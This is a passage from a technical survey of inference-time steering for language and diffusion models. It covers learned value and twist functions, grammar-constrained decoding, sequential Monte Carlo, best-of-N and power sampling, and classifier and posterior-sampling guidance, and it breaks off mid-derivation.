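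A computer cannot simulate infinite noise, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports having to cap the schedule near the starting noise and take smaller steps there. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove for Gaussian data that any schedule that is not fully memoryless, including every capped one, misses the target. But the error can be very small. In the one-dimensional example, capping σ at its value at t = 0.01 leaves a squared correlation of about 0.00001 between the start and the output, far too small to affect the mean or variance noticeably. The main drawback of the cap and the strong early noise is the extra computation for small steps.

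Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks, avoid the problem because every trajectory starts from the same fully blank state, x_0. This makes h_0 a single number, so there is nothing to reweight. *MDNS* (2025) shows that such a process is memoryless and ends in the intended distribution if the rate of filling in blanks, added up over time, is infinite.

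## Steering a language model token by token with a learned value function

Anyone who can read a language model's next-token probabilities can steer it without changing its parameters, given an estimate ĥ of the twist function. The sampler applies the exact step rule with ĥ in place of h, then rescales the results to sum to one:

q(x_{t+1} | x_t) = p0(x_{t+1} | x_t) ĥ_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) / Σ p0(x' | x_t) ĥ_{t+1}(x')

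The sum runs over the vocabulary. Only the ratios between candidates matter, because any factor they all share cancels.

If ĥ is exact, the denominator equals h_t(x_t) and the step probabilities multiply to the target p*. With a learned ĥ, the denominator no longer matches ĥ_t, so the factors don't cancel and the finished texts follow a somewhat different distribution. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves that a sampler which extends a single text this way cannot come arbitrarily close to the target unless the value estimate is perfect. Resampling among many partial texts can correct the error.

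The extra computation per token depends on how the value network evaluates the candidates. One design takes the text plus one candidate and returns one number, so it needs a separate evaluation for every candidate. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) kept this manageable by using a small network and considering only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. The other design returns values for the whole vocabulary at once, so each token requires one pass through the base model and one through the value network. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both designs on competition mathematics problems. Separate evaluation solved 67.4% of the validation problems, and the whole-vocabulary design solved 66.4%.

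The sampler also has to draw from q. Always taking the highest-scoring token, the greedy rule, produces the same text on every run, and that text may not be the most likely one. Suppose the target gives 20% to each of three texts that start with *a* and 40% to a single text that starts with *b*. The token *a* has a probability of 60%, so the greedy rule picks it and ends with a text half as likely as the one that starts with *b*.

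### Learning from finished texts

When a finished text either has a property or lacks it, h_t is a probability, so Yang and Klein estimate it with a classifier. They label each finished text y = 1 or y = 0, attach that label to every prefix of the text, and minimise

−y log ĥ(x_t) − (1 − y) log(1 − ĥ(x_t))

The same prefix can appear with both labels because it can continue in different ways. The loss is lowest when ĥ equals the share of positive labels for each prefix. That share is h_t if the base model wrote the continuations, but not if they came from somewhere else.

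Yang and Klein's hardest test was having GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, complete a couplet with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. They trained the classifiers on 10 million of the model's own generations. Given 154 first lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, the steered model passed a rule-based checker 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, which reflects the checker's limits more than the quality of his verse. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The word "clear" would have made sense after seven syllables, but the model wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth.

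The weakness of this method is that its labels are noisy, because each one records the outcome of a single random continuation. If the property is rare, almost every label is 0. For example, if the base model produces the property once in a million texts, 10 million generations would contain about ten positive examples.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, handle numerical rewards by regression. Their network reads a prefix and predicts the reward of the finished text, with the loss

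½ (V̂(x_t) − r(x_T))²

The expected reward, not the soft value, minimizes this loss. Mudgal and colleagues' sampler nevertheless multiplies token probabilities by exp(V̂/β). They prove that this rule is optimal for a different objective, which weighs the KL penalty for one token against the reward expected if the unsteered base model finishes the text. As in the two-token example, the rule undervalues prefixes from which later steering could reach high reward.

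Zhou and colleagues show that a smaller β does not fix this. In their example, one branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the other gives 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. As β approaches zero, guidance by expected reward always takes the first branch and gets 0.1, while guidance by the soft value takes the second and steers to the ending with reward 1.

Regressing on exp(r/β) instead of r would give h_t directly. However, such averages are unstable when β is small. Zhou and colleagues get around this by learning the whole distribution of rewards that the base model would earn from each prefix. For answers that are either right or wrong, that means learning one probability p̂ with the classification loss above, then computing

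ĥ = p̂ exp(1/β) + (1 − p̂)

The same network then works for any β.

### Learning from the next step

The recursion for h_t provides a training signal at every token, without a fresh continuation for each prefix. Soft Q-learning penalises the network for violating it:

(log Σ p0(x_{t+1} | x_t) ĥ_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − log ĥ_t(x_t))²

At the last token, the loss compares log ĥ_T with r/β. The prefixes can come from any source, as long as the developer can compute the base model's next-token probabilities and score some finished texts. Summing over every possible next token removes the noise that sampling a single token would add.

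The drawback is that the network supplies its own training targets, which are mostly wrong early in training. Information about the reward reaches the start of a text only through a long chain of later estimates. Zhou and colleagues avoid the method because it is notoriously unstable in deep networks. Zhu and Lu point out that the one-step loss limits the disagreement between neighbouring values, while regression on finished texts limits the error in each value. This difference affects how errors compound over a long text.

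Mudgal and colleagues tested a one-step loss of this kind on the smallest PaLM 2 model, again with the expected reward in place of the soft value. When the reward was response length, a value network trained with this loss made much less noisy predictions than one trained by regression on finished texts. The advantage disappeared with a reward learned from human preferences. Both networks then agreed with about 63% of human comparisons on finished responses, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they were meant to predict.

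Token-by-token steering barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness in those experiments. A coarser method worked better. It draws several blocks of, say, 32 tokens from the base model, keeps the block with the highest value, and repeats. On the length task, six candidates per block matched best-of-50, which draws 50 complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-K still did better than the block method. Because the block method always keeps the highest-value block, it does not sample from p* either.

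### Learning from samples of the target

Since the target probability of a prefix is its base probability times h_t/Z, the twist function is, up to a constant, the ratio of the two. A classifier can learn such a ratio by telling samples of one distribution from samples of the other, a technique known as noise-contrastive estimation. Lawson, Raventós and colleagues (2022), in *SIXO*, used it for time-series models, including one of a neuron's voltage, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to language models. The loss is

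−E_p*[log sigmoid(log ĥ_t)] − E_p0[log(1 − sigmoid(log ĥ_t))]

At the minimum of the loss, log ĥ_t equals log h_t − log Z, and the constant log Z cancels when the sampler compares tokens. The method needs prefixes from both the target and the base model, and it works poorly when the two distributions are far apart. A classifier can then separate them almost perfectly even if its estimated ratio is badly wrong, so training does little to correct the ratio.

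Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, takes its negative examples from a different place. Let π_t be the distribution over prefixes proportional to p0 ĥ_t, which is what the current network implies the target looks like. The loss adds up KL(p*, π_t) over all prefix lengths, and each training step moves the parameters in the direction

E_p*[∇ log ĥ_t] − E_π_t[∇ log ĥ_t]

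where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The first term raises ĥ on prefixes of target samples, the positives. The second lowers it on prefixes that the network currently favours, the negatives. When π_t matches the target, the two terms cancel and learning stops. Zhao and colleagues chose this order of the divergence because it heavily penalises a network that gives low probability to beginnings the target often uses. A sampler that discards such a beginning early cannot recover it.

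Zhao and colleagues cannot sample directly from π_t, so they sample from the base model or the steered model and reweight the samples. This is noisy when a few samples carry most of the weight. Positive samples are even harder to get because they must come from the target, and sampling from the target is the problem the network is supposed to solve.

Exact positives are sometimes available anyway through rejection sampling, the accept-or-reject filter that defined the target. Every prefix of an accepted sequence is an exact sample for its length. The filter needs an upper bound on the factor that multiplies p0. That bound is one for a constraint or a probability, but it may be unknown for a general reward. Rejection sampling is slow when the desired property is rare, but the developer runs it only during training.

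Simulating the observation avoids discarding texts. For example, a classifier might assign each book review a probability for each rating from one to five stars. We draw a review x from the base model, then draw a rating o from the classifier's probabilities for that review. The pair has probability p0(x) p(o | x), which equals p(o) p(x | o) by Bayes' rule. The review is therefore an exact posterior sample for the rating that was drawn.

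This works well for training one value network that takes the rating as an input, since every draw is useful for some rating. It doesn't help when the target is a single rare event. If one-star reviews are rare under the base model, the simulation will seldom produce one, and waiting for one is rejection sampling again. Without exact samples, Zhao and colleagues weight many complete texts by their true rewards, which gives only approximate positive samples.

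### Value guidance on Llama models

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, open models from 2024, with a value network of 1 billion parameters and β = 0.1. To generate the network's training data, the steered model starts an answer, and the base model takes over at a random point and finishes it. The labels still describe the base model's continuations, as the definition of h requires, but the prefixes resemble those the network will evaluate during steering. The table compares the method with guidance by expected reward, using grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH).

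| Base model (8 billion parameters) and test | Base accuracy | Expected reward: accuracy | Soft value: accuracy | Expected reward: KL | Soft value: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

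Using the soft value instead of the expected reward adds only 0.6 to 2.2 points of accuracy, but it cuts the divergence from the base model by more than half. The formulas suggest that this is because weighting by exp(expected reward/β) exaggerates the differences between tokens that often lead to correct answers. At β = 0.1, if one token leads to a correct answer half the time and another a quarter of the time, the exact weight is 2 times larger for the first token, while the expected-reward weight is 12 times larger. When success is rare, the expected-reward weights differ too little. For tokens with success chances of 1% and 0.1%, they differ by a factor of 1.09, while the exact weights differ by a factor of nearly 10.

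A small value network can also steer a much larger model. The 1-billion-parameter network raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. The gain for the older Llama 3 70B was about one percentage point. All these runs sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens, so they measure accuracy under a sharpened version of q, not whether the samples follow p*.

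The advantage of steering shrinks when the developer generates several answers and selects among them. Zhou and colleagues also used the value network to choose the best of eight finished answers. On MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this scored 54.0% with or without steering. When a vote weighted by the network's scores decided the answer instead, steering raised the score slightly, from 59.2% to 60.6%. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that choosing among complete responses beat token-level steering when they traded helpfulness against harm. However, steering requires only one answer and a small second network, rather than eight answers.

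Steering worked best on a task where the base model had learned a flawed strategy. The model is given a graph in which several paths leave a central node, and must write out the path to a given goal. Next-token training teaches it to pick a first step at random and follow that path to the end, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning fine-tuning never got past this level. Value guidance came close to 100%, with either the soft value or the expected reward. The base model already gave the correct first step a reasonable probability, and the value network only had to identify it.

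### Why masking illegal tokens is not conditioning

Programs that read a model's output often need valid JSON or SQL. The usual technique, grammar-constrained decoding, sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) showed that this masking distorts the model's distribution. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) observe that masking amounts to setting h, here the probability that the finished text will be valid, to 1 for every token the grammar allows.

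*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A base model writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, 17 strings in all. Conditioning on validity should give each valid string a probability of 1/17.

| First digit | Base probability | h | Probability with masking | Exact probability |
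|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

Both first digits are legal, so the mask leaves them equally likely. After a 0, it forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore appears half the time instead of about 6% of the time, and each other valid string appears about half as often as it should.

Masking is exact only when all the legal tokens at a step are equally likely to lead to a valid text. Nie and colleagues measured masking's error for Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, which the model would complete correctly about once in 10 million tries.

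For general grammars, computing h exactly is at least as hard as counting the valid strings, even if the base model ignores context. Errors in estimates of h also have to be small relative to h itself. Nie and colleagues prove that if legal tokens have an average h of m and no estimate is off by more than δ, the next-token distribution is within δ/(m − δ) of the exact one. When m = 0.01, this guarantees a distance below 0.12 for δ = 0.001 but gives no useful guarantee for δ = 0.005.

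Özgü and colleagues learn the correction with the same kind of labels that Yang and Klein used. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained texts from Mistral-7B, record whether each one parses, and fit a logistic regression. Its inputs are the candidate token and the internal state of the parser that already computes the mask. Across 14 grammars for formulas over short binary numbers, the average KL divergence from the exact distribution fell from 0.16 with masking to 0.04 with the learned correction. Generation took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because the corrected model produced long forced endings less often.

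The main competitor in that test, the adaptive sampler from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, learns from the invalid prefixes it generates. It took 16.6 seconds per text and ended further from the target than plain masking did. But Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the sampler can need thousands of samples to start converging. The learned correction was less reliable on database queries, where it beat masking on three of four and lost on the one that joined two tables.

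## Drawing many continuations and reweighting them: particle and Markov chain methods for language models

A sampler that extends a single text with an imperfect value estimate cannot undo its errors. A sampler that draws many texts can, by giving each one a weight that corrects for how the text was drawn. The simplest such method, importance sampling, waits until the texts are complete. It draws N outputs from a proposal q and gives each the weight

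w(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x)

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z as long as q can produce every output that the target can. Picking one of the N outputs with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from p*. If q equals p*, every weight equals Z. As q moves away from p*, a few outputs hold most of the weight. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(p*, q). A divergence of 10 requires roughly e^10, or 22,000, samples.

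### Best-of-N and soft best-of-N

When the proposal is the base model, the weight is exp(r/β). Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to this weight. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N, which keeps the output with the highest reward. With β fixed, the distribution of its samples approaches p* as N grows.

Best-of-N also has an explicit distribution, which Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, write as

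p0(x) · N · C(x)^(N−1)

Here C(x) is the share of base-model outputs whose reward is no higher than that of x. If rewards never tie, C(x) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model, which makes the divergence from the base model easy to compute:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

When outputs can tie in reward, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. If each output is paired with a random tie-breaking number, the formula is exact for the pairs, and dropping the number can only reduce the divergence. Two draws of the same text also tie, so for a language model the formula is, strictly speaking, only a bound, but it is close if no single reward value is common.

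The bound is loose for 0-or-1 rewards. In the toy case where half of the base model's outputs are valid, best-of-4 returns a valid output 94% of the time. Its divergence from the base model is 0.46, while the bound is 0.64. With ties broken at random, valid outputs keep their relative frequencies, so best-of-4 samples exactly from p* with β = 0.37. For 0-or-1 rewards, best-of-N always matches p* at some temperature, but the temperature depends on how often the base model succeeds.

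For other rewards the two distributions differ, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of outputs. It can make an output at most N times as likely, however high its reward. In practice this sacrifices little reward. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-100 raises the average reward by 2.51 standard deviations at a divergence of 3.62, and p* at the same divergence raises it by 2.69. The main limitation is the number of draws required, since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 draws per answer. If the reward is flawed, more draws also turn up more outputs that exploit the flaws.

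### Resampling unfinished texts

Importance sampling completes every text, even those that went wrong in the first few tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead reweights partial texts, called particles, and moves computation to the promising ones. The twisted version that Zhao and colleagues apply to language models works as follows.

1. Propose: extend each of the N particles by one token drawn from q.
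2. Weight: give each particle the weight w_t = [p0(x_t | x_{t−1}) / q(x_t | x_{t−1})] · ĥ_t(x_t) / ĥ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}), with ĥ_0 = 1.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, then make the weights equal again.
4. Repeat until the last token, where exp(r/β) replaces ĥ_T. Then pick one finished text in proportion to its final weight.

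Multiplying together the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z.

The earlier two-token example, in which b is the more likely first token under the target, illustrates one resampling step. Suppose the proposal is the base model, the twist is exact, and four particles have first tokens a, a, a and b.

| Particle | First token | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
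|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2.72 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 2 | a | 2.72 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 3 | a | 2.72 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 4 | b | 10.07 | 55% | 2.21 |

A typical result of resampling is a, a, b, b. The share of b has doubled to 50%, but the target share is 79%. The average weight is 4.56, while the true Z is 6.39. Both values are too low because the first draw happened to contain only one b. If the base model had produced two of each token, the average weight would have been 6.39 and the expected share of b after resampling would have been 79%.

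The estimate of Z is unbiased even when the twist is poor. The intermediate values of ĥ cancel along each trajectory, as they do in the exact step rule, so the product of the weights is p0 exp(r/β)/q whatever ĥ is. Resampling keeps the estimate unbiased because a particle with twice the average weight receives two copies on average, each with the average weight.

If the example uses the exponential of the expected reward instead of the exact twist, the twist is 2.72 after a and 1 after b. With many particles, the average first weight is 1.86, and resampling cuts the share of b to 27%. The last step corrects for this: its weight is 1 for texts that start with a and 10.07 on average for texts that start with b, for an overall average of 3.44. The product of 1.86 and 3.44 is 6.39, as before. The poor twist makes the estimate noisier because the few surviving b particles hold most of the weight.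 The guarantee covers only the estimate of Z. The text that the algorithm picks follows p* only in the limit of many particles.

Effective sample size measures how unevenly the weight is spread:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the table it is 2.7 out of 4. Resampling adds randomness and reduces variety among the particles, so most implementations resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold such as N/2 or N/3. A high ESS does not prove that the particles cover the target. If all four first tokens had been "a", the weights would have been equal and the ESS 4, although the particles would have missed 79% of the target's probability.

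The proposal determines how much correction the weights have to do. Zhao and colleagues prove that the weights at a single step vary least when q is proportional to p0(x_t | x_{t−1}) ĥ_t(x_t), the same rule that steers a single text token by token. The weight is then

Σ p0(x' | x_{t−1}) ĥ_t(x') / ĥ_{t−1}(x_{t−1})

This weight no longer depends on which token the sampler drew. Its numerator is the normalising sum that single-text steering computes and then discards, and SMC uses it to correct the error. If ĥ is exact, all particles have equal weights and no resampling is necessary. Zhu and Lu show that if ĥ is inexact, the computation SMC needs still grows only polynomially with the length T when the one-step error of ĥ is of order 1/T.

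### Grammars, test cases and simulators

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used SMC to impose constraints on language models with about as much computation as beam search, which extends several partial texts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Loula and colleagues extended the approach to constraints that are slow to check, without learning a twist. Their method uses a grammar that is quick to check to mask illegal tokens in the proposal, and slower checks, such as running a partial program, to reweight the particles.

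Each step multiplies a particle's weight by the total probability the base model gave to the legal tokens. This corrects the distortion caused by masking. In the earlier example with five binary digits, masking produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17. After the first 0, the only legal token has probability 1/2 at each of the four remaining steps, so 00000 ends with a weight of 1/16, while every other valid string has a weight of 1. Reweighting reduces the share of 00000 to exactly 1/17.

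Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on four tasks. The molecule scores are a standard measure of drug-likeness, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Model | Base model | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formal planning goal | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 41.9% |
| Designing drug-like molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | 21.3% | 40.7% |
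| Database queries in SQL | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 53.1% | 62.0% |

On three of the tasks, small models with SMC beat models more than eight times larger. Part of this advantage comes from the checks. For data science, the checker runs each partial program on the supplied test case and looks for errors, which gives the sampler information that a model writing in one pass lacks.

Comparing SMC with importance sampling that uses the same checks isolates the effect of resampling. On three tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well, and on the planning task it needed between a fifth and a half as many. When both methods used ten particles, resampling made no significant difference to SQL accuracy. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

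Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to the target, using one representative problem per task. The methods that scored best generally came closest, which suggests that better sampling accounts for some of the gain. Correcting for the mask alone improved accuracy only modestly.

### Reasoning with a step-by-step reward model

No grammar can detect a reasoning error in a mathematical solution, so *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a partial solution. The algorithm extends every particle by one reasoning step, scores that step with the reward model, and resamples. Feng and colleagues had earlier proposed a twisted form of SMC for language models.

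Beam search is the search method closest to particle filtering. If the reward model overrates a partial solution, beam search may discard every alternative. Resampling in particle filtering is random, so lower-scoring partial solutions can survive. With cached prefixes, generating the text takes about as much compute as writing N complete answers, so N serves as a common compute budget for particle filtering, best-of-N and search.

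On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 AIME, a harder high-school competition, the particle method's accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster with budget than that of the search methods. The baselines included weighted best-of-N and a variant of beam search that runs several independent subtrees. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct passed GPT-4o with four particles, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached the level of o1 with 32. GPT-4o and o1 are general models from 2024, while the Qwen models are specialised for mathematics, so the comparison with search at equal budget is better evidence about the algorithm.

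The algorithm resamples in proportion to the exponential of a partial solution's score, without dividing by the previous score as the twisted weight would. A strong first step therefore counts again at each later step, so the algorithm does not sample from the target defined by a reward on the finished answer. The resulting distribution favours solutions that look good throughout, which may be useful, but it penalises correct solutions that look unpromising until late.

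### Revising a complete answer

Markov chain methods keep one text and revise it repeatedly. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the sampler picks a random position in the current text x, regenerates everything after it to obtain a new text x', and accepts the change with probability

min(1, [p*(x') q(x | x')] / [p*(x) q(x' | x)])

where q(x' | x) is the probability of proposing x' from x. Otherwise it keeps x. The constant Z cancels. If the base model writes the new ending and the texts have equal length, the ratio reduces to exp((r(x') − r(x))/β), so the chain always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse text. Run for long enough, it produces samples from p*. The difficulty is that the revisions have to happen one after another, and "long enough" can be exponentially long.

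Puri and colleagues combine the two approaches by rerunning the particle filter with an earlier answer kept in the population. They report that rerunning the filter helps only when the population is fairly large.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applies Metropolis–Hastings without an external reward. Its target is the power distribution, proportional to p0(x)^α with α > 1, which shifts probability toward texts that are already likely under the base model. This is the usual exponential target with r(x) = log p0(x) and β = 1/(α − 1). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also makes this connection.

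Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every token. Suppose one text starts with *a* and has probability 40%, and two texts start with *b* and have probability 30% each. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling produces a text starting with *a* 16% of the time, because *b* is the more likely first token. The power distribution produces one 61% of the time, because the most likely text starts with *a*.

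Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten revisions after each block, proposing new text at low temperature. On MATH500, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For comparison, they train the same models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on mathematics problems with known answers.

Power sampling came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO on MATH500 for two Qwen models, and with several attempts per problem, it solved more problems than GRPO. Its largest win over GRPO was 59.8 points, with Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. But that GRPO model scored 13.4%, below its base model's 21.3%, so part of the margin reflects training that damaged the model's coding.

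### Faster power sampling

Newer methods reduce the computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) revises mainly at positions where the base model's next-token probability is spread over many tokens, instead of choosing positions uniformly. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) replaces the Markov chain with an estimate of the twist. It shows that the exact next-token probability is proportional to the token's low-temperature probability times the sum of p0^α over all continuations. The method estimates that sum by sampling a few continuations for each of the likeliest next tokens. This reduces latency more than tenfold compared with the Markov chain.

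*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses particles with no estimate of the future. The paper proves that, among proposals that depend only on the text so far, sampling at temperature 1/α minimises the variance of each step's weights. The weight is then the sum of p0^α over the possible next tokens, which is high when the model is confident. The experiments use 64 particles and raise α from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences in confidence do not eliminate most of the particles.

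Their results on MATH500 are as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| One low-temperature sample | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Best-of-64, chosen by likelihood | 67.0% | 71.4% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 78.0% |

Low-temperature sampling alone accounted for most of the improvement over an ordinary sample. Power-SMC beat best-of-64 by 4 to 5 points with the same number of candidates. In a separate test, turning off resampling lowered its score by 3.6 points. Power-SMC took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling on these two models, while Metropolis–Hastings took 18 to 28 times as long.

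### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers gets close to its target at realistic compute budgets. In their runs of Power-SMC, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset, and the final particles descended from only six distinct prefixes. The likelihood of the outputs barely changed with α. The Markov chain behaved like a hill-climbing algorithm, accepting almost only texts that were more likely than the current one. Ji and colleagues' average also reduces to its largest term, because the likelihoods of long continuations differ by enormous factors.

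If so, simpler selection should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried standard best-of-N on low-temperature samples, ranked by average log-probability per token. They also tried a method close to beam search. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the 4 most likely of 16 partial answers and copies them. On MATH500, this second method came within one point of Power-SMC for all three models, while standard best-of-N matched Power-SMC on one model and trailed by about 3 points on the other two. These results support selecting partial answers by likelihood, but they don't show that waiting until the end to select works just as well.

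They also fine-tuned models to reproduce the power distribution directly. This gave the best results of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500, but did worse than Power-SMC on Phi-3.5-mini. On the Qwen base model, training collapsed into very short answers, because every extra token lowers a text's probability and raising that probability to the power α magnifies the drop. If ten more tokens make a text about 2.7 times less likely under the base model, they make it about 55 times less likely when α = 4. The approximate samplers avoided this failure because they never converged to the power distribution.

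Sharpening can also hurt when a developer combines several samples, for example by majority vote. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) finds that power sampling can raise the overall share of correct solutions while making the combined answers worse. Power sampling concentrates probability on a few dominant solutions, and a fixed α sharpens the distribution far more on some problems than on others.

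The evidence that sampling can replace reinforcement learning is weaker on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's sampler with its original settings on newer Qwen3 base models and compared it with GRPO-trained versions of the same models. Ordinary sampling here uses a temperature of 0.6, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

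| Test and base model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 4B | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH500, 8B | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| AIME 2024, 4B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, 4B | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, 8B | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

The gains on MATH500 look much smaller than Karan and Du's, partly because the baseline already samples at a reduced temperature. There is no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler also handled long answers poorly. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1%.

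Zhang and colleagues then let the 4B base model write the answers but inserted the GRPO model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of GRPO's gain across 120 AIME problems. Forcing only the opening word "Alright", which the GRPO model almost always used, recovered 35% of the gain. When they kept that opening but inserted the base model's top token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the GRPO model's tokens. Most of the benefit of those later tokens therefore came from tokens the base model did not rank first.

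## Gradient guidance in diffusion models and the error of its usual shortcut

As derived earlier, the optimal way to steer a continuous diffusion model is to add the drift σ²∇log h_t. Guidance methods differ mainly in how they estimate that gradient.

### Classifier guidance

Suppose a developer has a diffusion model of animal photographs and wants only cats. Let y be the label "cat", take log p(y | x_T) as the reward and set β = 1. The twist function is then

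h_t(x_t) = E_p0[p(y | x_T) | x_t] = p(y | x_t)

The average chance that the finished image is a cat equals the chance of "cat" given the noisy state. The optimal drift is therefore σ²∇log p(y | x_t), where p(y | x_t) is a classifier for noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol trained such a classifier in 2021 by adding noise to labelled images and training a network to predict the original labels. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) explains that if the classifier is exact, adding its gradient with a weight of 1 gives the conditional distribution at each noise level.

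Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of scores. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy states, which a diffusion network learns during training:

∇log p(x_t | y) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t)

The classifier has to be accurate at every noise level. One trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to give sensible predictions, let alone sensible gradients, when the state is mostly noise. A new reward therefore requires a new noise-aware classifier.

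### Scoring the denoised estimate

Many rewards have a known formula, so they need no training. For example, if y is a blurred photograph and we know the blur, we can compute how closely a candidate sharp image, once blurred, matches y. But the formula applies only to finished images, and h_t averages it over all the finished images that denoising x_t could produce.

Diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the average. It applies the reward to the denoised estimate, which the base model supplies at no extra cost:

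E[exp(r(x_T)/β) | x_t] ≈ exp(r(E[x_T | x_t])/β)

*On Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Delgadino, 2026) describes the usual shortcut as passing the expectation inside and hoping for the best. The gradient then comes from differentiating through the reward and the diffusion network.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. Let the base model's outputs x_T follow N(0, 1), and let x_t be x_T plus noise of variance 1. Given x_t, the finished output has mean x_t/2 and variance 0.5. Suppose a measurement c has log-likelihood −(x_T − c)²/(2τ²), and take β = 1. Averaging the likelihood over the possible outputs adds their variance to τ², so the two gradients are

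exact: (c − x_t/2) / (2(τ² + 0.5))

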